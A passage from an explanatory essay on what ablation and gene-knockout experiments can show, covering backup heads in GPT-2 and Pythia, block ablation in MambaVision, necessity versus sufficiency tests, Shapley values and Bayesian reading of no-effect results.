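Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, among the components responsible. They used the same name task and set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero. Let $D$ be the direct contribution that the ablation removes. The margin then falls by

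$$H=D-R-B-N,$$

where $R$ is the suppression released by the copy-suppressing heads, $B$ is the net change in all the other remaining components, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling.

With ten heads removed, the network repaired 0.97 of the loss. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this, the other components 0.51, and rescaling the remaining 0.14. The suppressing heads subtracted only 0.41 in the intact model, which limits how much can be recovered when they stop suppressing. With twenty or more heads removed, the other components supplied at least twice as much as released suppression.

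The 0.51 is a net change across many components, some of which may be counterweights that do not suppress copying, so it doesn't mean that half of the repair was triggered. The calculation shows where the repair came from, but finding out whether those components responded gradually or switched on would require varying the amount of damage.

The balance also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues removed a direct contribution of 0.5 from each of six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, repaired about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired only about 0.12. The suppressing heads had been subtracting about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had much less suppression to release.

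The team suggests that small models need more suppression because their middle layers favor the right name too strongly. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. If suppression exists to correct this overshoot, its release after an ablation is a by-product, much as tolerance of gene loss may be a by-product of coping with heat or hunger. Measurements during training support this idea only weakly, because the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together but the team did not change one to see whether the other followed.

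Large models still have heads that respond to damage. In a separate test on the 12-billion-parameter model, the ablation lowered the margin by 0.58. When the team held selected backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by 0.88, so the response of those heads had prevented a further drop of 0.30. But the net change across all the remaining attention heads, apart from the suppressing ones, was only 0.07. Some heads may have responded in ways that made the damage worse, which canceled much of the backup heads' effect.

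An ablation that looks harmless in a small model may therefore damage a larger one. The team found the same pattern with milder damage, when they stored the retrieval heads' weights with only 4 bits of precision. In the smallest Pythia model, 55% of the lost contribution showed up as a lower margin, compared with 91% in the largest.

### Whether any disturbance would do the same

An ablation removes information, but it also disturbs the running sum, and a network might react to the disturbance regardless of which information is missing. Kousar and Zia (2026) separated these effects in a family of image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read the patches of an image in sequence while updating a running state. For each ablation, Kousar and Zia made a control disturbance of the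 same size in the same place by shuffling the ablation's changes among the numbers in the block's output.

Removing one block from the smallest model lowered its accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled disturbances did almost as much damage, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 points (90% interval). Most of the small loss from removing a block is therefore weak evidence about what the block computes. The test can detect the effect of a block's content when it matters. In DeiT-Small, which has only attention blocks, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled controls. The models differ partly because removing a single MambaVision block does so little damage. Relative to that damage, the effect of block content on accuracy was about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T, which, like DeiT-Small, has only attention blocks.

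With all its attention blocks removed together, however, the smallest MambaVision lost 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Shuffling can also stop disturbances in different blocks from reinforcing one another, so Kousar and Zia ran a stricter control that applied the same shuffle to all the blocks in each stage of the network. Under this control, the model lost 7.8 points, or 2.5 times the sum of the control's single-block losses. Across three model sizes and both types of block, removing the blocks together produced losses 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single losses, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for the stricter controls. The blocks together must therefore provide something the network needs, even though it can spare any one of them.

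For neighboring pairs, the stricter control reproduced most of the extra damage. Only one of the four strongest pairs caused significantly more damage than its control. Ablating two parts can therefore have a large joint effect even when neither part is the other's backup. A similar control could help explain why removing the two rows together in DNABERT-2 was so harmful.

Kousar and Zia describe the group result as compensation, but the losses in accuracy could occur without any block responding to damage. Several blocks could carry overlapping information, so that enough remains when one is missing, just as either of two gene copies may make enough protein alone. In that case, the damage would neither trigger a response in the remaining blocks nor remove something that had been opposing them.

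### What fixed weights allow

Because a transformer's weights stay fixed, its later layers can respond only to the residual stream, the running sum of earlier layers' outputs. If two ablations leave the same values in that stream, all later computation is identical, regardless of how the researcher made the change. In cells, the method of disabling a gene can matter, because transcriptional adaptation is triggered by the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA rather than by the loss of the protein. Ablating a head produces no equivalent by-product that the rest of the network could detect.

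*RPL22* is the closest biological match to a counterweight, because its protein suppresses its paralog until the gene is lost. The yeast gene *LYS20* is harder to classify. Its protein increases when cells lack *LYS21* and are in medium without lysine, but the feedback behind that increase presumably exists in normal cells too. Deleting *LYS21*, like fully ablating part of a network, tests only one dose. Reducing *LYS21* activity in steps would show whether the Lys20 protein rises in proportion to the shortage or only after the shortage passes a threshold.

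Cells can also change in lasting ways. They can keep a gene more active than before, and a population of cells can acquire mutations that restore its growth. A network's weights, however, change only if someone retrains it. It may then recover in ways that its original connections did not allow, which is more like evolution than like a cell's immediate response.

Even with fixed weights, a language model can adjust to damage a little more when it writes a long answer, because it reads its own earlier words. Damage that spoils one word can affect the words after it, but the model may also correct the mistake later in the answer. Experiments that measure a single word, such as "true" or a name, cannot detect this recovery.

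## What a knockout without effect does and does not show

If researchers remove a part and detect no change, the system did not need that part for the outcome they measured, in the setting they tested, while its other parts were present. A different measure, setting or set of remaining parts could produce a different result.

Whether a knockout appears to have an effect can depend on what researchers measure, as in a 1997 case that Boone recounts in *Robustness and Modularity*. Mice without the melanocortin 5 receptor looked, grew and reproduced normally, and several hormone tests found nothing wrong. In an unrelated stress test, the researchers made the mice swim for three minutes and noticed that the knockouts took longer to dry. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as normal, and they had severe trouble regulating their body temperature. The knockout had impaired their exocrine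 glands, which release substances onto surfaces such as the skin.

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) varied the task and the standard for success in a computer model of a fly's walking circuits. A previously published circuit of 148 neurons was enough for walking, but it failed if it lost any one of its three interneurons, which connect other neurons. When the team accepted somewhat worse walking, other circuits of about the same size also passed. Changing the task had a larger effect. The best circuits found for two different tasks shared only three of the 11 neurons they used between them, not counting the input and output neurons that every circuit had to include. So a neuron needed for one task may be unnecessary for another.

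### Needed, sufficient and contributing

A part is needed if removing it from the intact system spoils the result. It is sufficient if restoring it alone, while the rest is not working properly, brings the result back. It contributes if some of the result comes through it in the intact system. In the toy metabolic network described earlier, the longer route can contribute most of the cell's molecule B, but the cell doesn't need that route if enzyme 1 could supply all the B.

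Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured necessity and sufficiency separately for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the name task. They paired each sentence with an altered version in which no name was repeated. To test necessity, they ran the normal sentence but replaced the head's output with its output from the altered one. To test sufficiency, they ran the altered sentence and replaced the head's output with its output from the normal one.

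Removing head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, lowered the margin for the right name by only 0.29, but restoring it alone raised the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. A researcher who used only removal would therefore underrate this head. Using only restoration would miss the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name. Restoring any one of them did almost nothing, although removing them one at a time did enough harm to place all nine among the 26 most important heads.

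Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this kind of disagreement with logic gates. If a later component works as long as it receives either of two signals (an OR gate), removing one signal has no effect, but restoring one is enough to make it work. If the component needs both signals (an AND gate), removing either stops it, and restoring only one does nothing. So removal tends to miss parts of OR gates, and restoration tends to miss parts of AND gates.

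A part's contribution is harder to pin down, because it can depend on which other parts are working. When Vaidyanathan's team removed the 26 heads of the documented circuit, the margin fell by 4.75. When they removed all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the margin by 1.44 while the circuit works but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is removed, so no single number describes their contribution.

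### How much a no-effect result should change a belief

A no-effect result is some evidence that a gene has no function, but how much depends on how often the test misses real functions. Suppose that, before the test, a geneticist thinks there is a 90% chance that a gene does something useful. Suppose also that 75% of useful genes show no effect when deleted, and that useless genes never show one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the gene is useful after a no-effect result is

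$$\frac{0.9\times0.75}{0.9\times0.75+0.1\times1}=\frac{0.675}{0.775}\approx0.87.$$

If knocking out a gene has no visible effect, the geneticist's confidence that the gene is useful should fall from 90% to 87%. If the test missed only 10% of useful genes, the same result should lower it to 47%.

These numbers are invented, but they imply that 77.5% of all knockouts would have no effect, close to the 78% found in HAP1 cells. Very different assumptions fit equally well. If only half of all genes were useful and the test missed 56% of the useful ones, 78% of knockouts would still have no effect, but a gene whose knockout had no effect would have only a 36% chance of being useful. The share of no-effect knockouts therefore cannot show how many genes have no function. Estimating that number takes other evidence, such as similar genes in distant species or signs of natural selection in the sequence.

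Repeating the test helps only if each repetition could detect an effect that the others missed. With eight independent tests, each missing 75% of useful genes, eight no-effect results would bring the probability that the gene is useful just below one-half. But if a paralog hides the loss in one medium, it will probably hide it in similar media too, so seven more tests of that kind would add little. The geneticist would learn much more by deleting the paralog as well.

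### Three systems with two parts

Three hypothetical systems each have two parts, A and B, and either work (a performance of 1) or fail (0). In the first, either part is enough. In the second, both are needed. In the third, only A is needed, and B does nothing.

| System | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
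| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| B is idle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing B alone can't show whether B is a perfect backup or completely idle, because it causes no loss in either case. Measurements of the intact system may not distinguish the two either, as Gong's team proved for dormant backup heads.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among its members. To calculate it, imagine adding the parts to an empty system one at a time, crediting each part with the change in performance when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For $n$ parts,

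$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_R\left[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\})-v(S_i(R))\right],$$

where $R$ is an order, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that arrive before part $i$, and $v$ is the performance of the system with only the listed parts working. If either part is enough, the one that arrives first gets all the credit. If both are needed, the one that arrives second gets it. Each part is first half the time and second half the time, so all four values are one-half.

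The interaction separates these two systems. It is

$$I=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing),$$

which matches the additive neutrality model used for double knockouts. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, use the same sign convention, in which a negative interaction means that the parts overlap and a positive one means that they depend on each other. Studies that measure damage instead of performance, such as *ApproxBrain*, reverse the signs.

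With two parts, the Shapley value and the interaction can both be calculated from the tests for need and sufficiency. The Shapley value of A is the average of the loss when A is removed from the intact system and the gain when A is restored alone. The interaction is the loss minus the gain. If the name mover in layer 9 is one part and the rest of GPT-2 small is the other, the interaction is 0.29 − 2.58, or about −2.3, so much of what the head can do overlaps with what the rest of the model does. The heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions, as expected for parts that depend on others.

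### Shapley values in practice

Kaufman's team studied five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. They had measurements for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of working and deleted genes, and predicted the rest. Two of the genes, *ELG1* and *RAD24*, still contributed to survival when *REV3*, which encodes a DNA-copying enzyme, was missing. The team therefore suspected that at least one more such enzyme was involved. They could not have inferred this from single knockouts of these genes.

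In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (2008), Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues used Shapley values to assign credit to genes in a flux balance model of yeast metabolism. Single knockouts identified 131 genes that contributed to growth, while multiple knockouts identified 215, but the 101 essential genes received about 95% of the credit. Single knockouts did much worse at identifying the genes that help make a particular product, such as an amino acid. For some products, they found only 20% of the contributing genes, and those genes had only 40% of the credit.

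The 95% figure partly reflects how credit is assigned to backups when calculating Shapley values. Suppose growth requires 101 essential genes plus either member of a duplicate pair. A duplicate earns credit only if it is added after all the essential genes but before its twin, which happens in one of every 10,506 orders. Each duplicate therefore receives only about a hundredth of the credit of an essential gene. Losing both would still kill the cell, so a low Shapley value does not mean that a gene's job is unimportant.

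The result can also depend on how much of a part the researcher removes. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested a small network that had learned to play Space Invaders. Removing one neuron with all its connections hardly changed the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. The neuron also had the highest Shapley value in the network. Without its self-connection, it apparently sent harmful signals to other neurons, which it could not do once it was removed entirely. A researcher who removed only whole neurons, one at a time, would have concluded that this neuron hardly mattered.

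### Whether planning sits in one place

These distinctions matter when researchers ask whether a neural network plans, or does some other kind of optimization, in one place. Planning here means comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one. If one component did this, researchers might be able to monitor or remove it.

If a network can still plan after a researcher ablates any single component, then no single component is necessary for planning. The planning could still be localized, however. The network might contain two complete planners, each able to do the job alone, the arrangement Chen and colleagues use to illustrate an OR gate. Or the planning might be spread across so many components that losing any one of them hardly matters.

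Suppose two networks have 100 components each. One contains two separate, complete planners, each made of five components and failing if it loses any of them. In the other, every component supplies 1% of the planning. No single ablation does much harm to either network. In the network with two planners, ablating a pair of components does harm only if it damages both planners, which is true of 25 of the 4,950 possible pairs. A researcher who tested 24 random pairs would have an 11% chance of including at least one of those 25. Mahdavi and colleagues tested 24 random pairs of neurons in their walking model and found no interactions, though they knew of another pair that interacted strongly.

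Removing a random half of the components would distinguish the two networks. The network with diffuse planning would lose about half of its planning ability in every trial, while the network with two planners would lose all of its planning ability in about 94% of trials and none in the rest. In a real network, such heavy damage would probably disrupt much more than planning, so the researcher would also need to test tasks that require no planning.

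A large effect can also mislead. In a chess-playing network, one component might only encode where the pieces are. Ablating it would ruin the network's planning even though the component does no planning itself. In GPT-2 small, for example, the model needs the heads that detect a repeated name to choose the right name, but those heads don't copy that name to the output. To check whether the chess component only supplies piece positions, a researcher could test whether the ablated network can still identify the piece on a given square. If it can't, the component was supplying information that the network needs for more than planning.

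### A chip whose design is known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the processor of an early Atari game console, a system that engineers fully understand. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors individually and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. All three games still started after removing any one of 1,565 transistors (45%), and none started after removing any one of 1,560 (44%). Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games from starting.

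If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs a particular transistor, a researcher could call it a "Donkey Kong transistor." Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion "grossly misleading," because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that are not specific to any game.

The 1,565 harmless transistor removals are also weak evidence that the chip has backups. Jonas and Kording note that starting three games takes the chip through only a narrow range of its possible states. Many of these transistors may have been idle during the test, like a spore-making gene in well-fed yeast.

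Testing combinations would help find backups, but it would not correct the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor. A transistor in an adding circuit could have a high Shapley value for starting that game even if it only helps to add. The value measures how much a part matters to an outcome, not which operation the part performs. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers would learn more from removals if the chip could repeat a single operation at every step, because each failure could then be traced to that operation.

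### Whether robust systems need a new account of causation

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argues that knockouts with no effect are a problem for interventionism, a leading account of causation. As Boone explains it, the account holds that X causes Y if changing X while holding other relevant things fixed would change Y. It relies on modularity, meaning that researchers can disrupt one causal relationship in a system without altering the others.

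In 2008 and 2009, Mitchell argued that many biological systems are not modular, citing an estimate that up to 30% of knockouts have little or no evident effect. Backup copies of a gene are only a minor problem for the assumption of modularity, because the rest of the system can go on working as before. But if the organism stays normal even after losing every copy, the network may have reorganized, with other genes now affecting the phenotype in new ways. The knockout would then have changed relationships it was supposed to leave alone, so comparing the mutant with a normal organism would not reveal what the gene normally does. Mitchell concluded that such systems require new ideas about causation and new methods for studying it.

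Boone replies that researchers can deal with a backup by finding it and intervening on both parts together. Yeast in medium without lysine survives the loss of *LYS20* or *LYS21* but not both. Its survival therefore depends on the pair but not on either gene alone. *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation* (2022) also starts from knockout experiments, and argues that such dependence supports the existence of higher-level causes.

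Boone argues that when a system reorganizes after a knockout, the later changes are also effects of the knockout, which reach other parts through feedback. Modularity does not rule that out. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first, and its other legs adjust over time, so a measurement made soon after the loss would show what the leg contributed.

Boone's main example is an experiment by Swensen and Bean (2005) on Purkinje cells, neurons in the cerebellum that fire in bursts. These bursts depend on sodium flowing into the cell. When the researchers partly blocked the sodium current with a fast-acting drug, the outward potassium current also fell almost at once, and the bursts continued. In mice without the gene for one type of sodium channel, the bursts also continued, but mainly because the calcium current had increased. Both methods reduced the same current, but the cells compensated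 differently depending on how long they had to adjust. In each case the researchers could trace the compensation to their intervention.

The reply succeeds in principle, and the dose experiments on language models support it, since most later components kept following roughly the same rule as the damage increased. It has two practical limits. Boone concedes that a system will appear to violate modularity if its feedback acts faster than the instrument can measure. Joint interventions require some idea of which parts to remove, because each extra part doubles the number of possible combinations. Mitchell is right that single knockouts can fail badly in robust systems, but that is a reason to design better interventions rather than abandon the interventionist account.

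### Where the comparison with genes breaks down

A yeast strain that lacks a gene has grown for many generations, so its remaining molecules are in a state that a living cell can reach. An ablated network, however, may be in a state that no text would produce. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for analyzing networks that score AI outputs, warns that zero ablation is especially likely to put a network in such a state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues raise the same objection to mean ablation, since an average of many outputs may match none of them.

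The method of removal may also affect which heads look like backups. Gong's team found that the backup heads, as a group, contributed much more after zero ablation of the name movers. Vaidyanathan's team instead replaced the name movers' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. The effect of another backup, head 2 in layer 10, did rise, from 0.05 to 0.31. The studies also measured importance in different ways, so the method of removal may not explain the whole difference.

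Evidence from networks is better in other respects. Because a researcher can rerun a network exactly, its results have almost none of the noise that hides small differences between yeast colonies. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of texts. Vaidyanathan's team, for example, could compare the damage on individual sentence pairs as well as on average, and found that on 860 of their 1,000 pairs, removing every head did less damage than removing the circuit. They could also insert one head's normal output into a damaged run, while geneticists have no comparably precise way to restore a single protein's activity in a cell.

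The redundancy also has a different origin. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the network's predictions. It does not copy a head and let the copies drift apart, as happens with duplicated genes. Calculations of how quickly a spare gene should decay therefore don't apply to backup heads.

The 90% starting probability in the Bayesian example doesn't carry over either. For a randomly chosen head and one narrow task, 10% might be more sensible. If the test again had a 75% chance of missing a real function, finding no effect would lower that probability only to about 8%.

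### Tests that exclude particular explanations

Researchers can often combine several tests. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) removes and restores the same set of heads, and scores the set as a whole so that the result includes interactions between the heads. But even joint tests can miss some relationships between parts. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network whose parts had known roles, then trained a model to infer those roles from the effects of removing parts one at a time and in pairs. The model identified redundant parts well, but not parts that depended on each other.

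Each test below excludes a specific explanation if it gives the stated result.

| Test | Result | Explanation it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the same outcome more precisely | Still no change | The effect was just below the old detection limit |
| Test more traits, conditions or tasks | No change in any of them | The part matters for one of those traits, conditions or tasks |
| Measure the part's activity in the intact system | The part is active | The part was idle during the test |
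| Remove a suspected backup as well | No extra harm | That backup alone was compensating |
| Remove a whole group, and compare with a random disturbance of the same size | Much more harm than the control | Any disturbance of that size would do the same damage |
| Restore the part alone in a damaged system | Performance recovers | The part carries nothing relevant to the task |
| Remove pieces of the part separately | No change | Helpful and harmful pieces were canceling out |
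| Delete a gene so that it makes no messenger RNA | Still no phenotype | Transcriptional adaptation was hiding the loss |
| Remake the knockout and test it promptly | Still no phenotype | New mutations had restored growth |
| Measure immediately after the removal | No change even then | Slow compensation was hiding the loss |
| Reduce a network component's output in small steps | Later components respond gradually | A backup switches on at a threshold |
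| Ablate a network component with several replacement values | The same result each time | The result came from one unusual value |
| If an ablation does harm, test a task that needs the same information but not the supposed function | That task is unaffected | The component only supplies that information |
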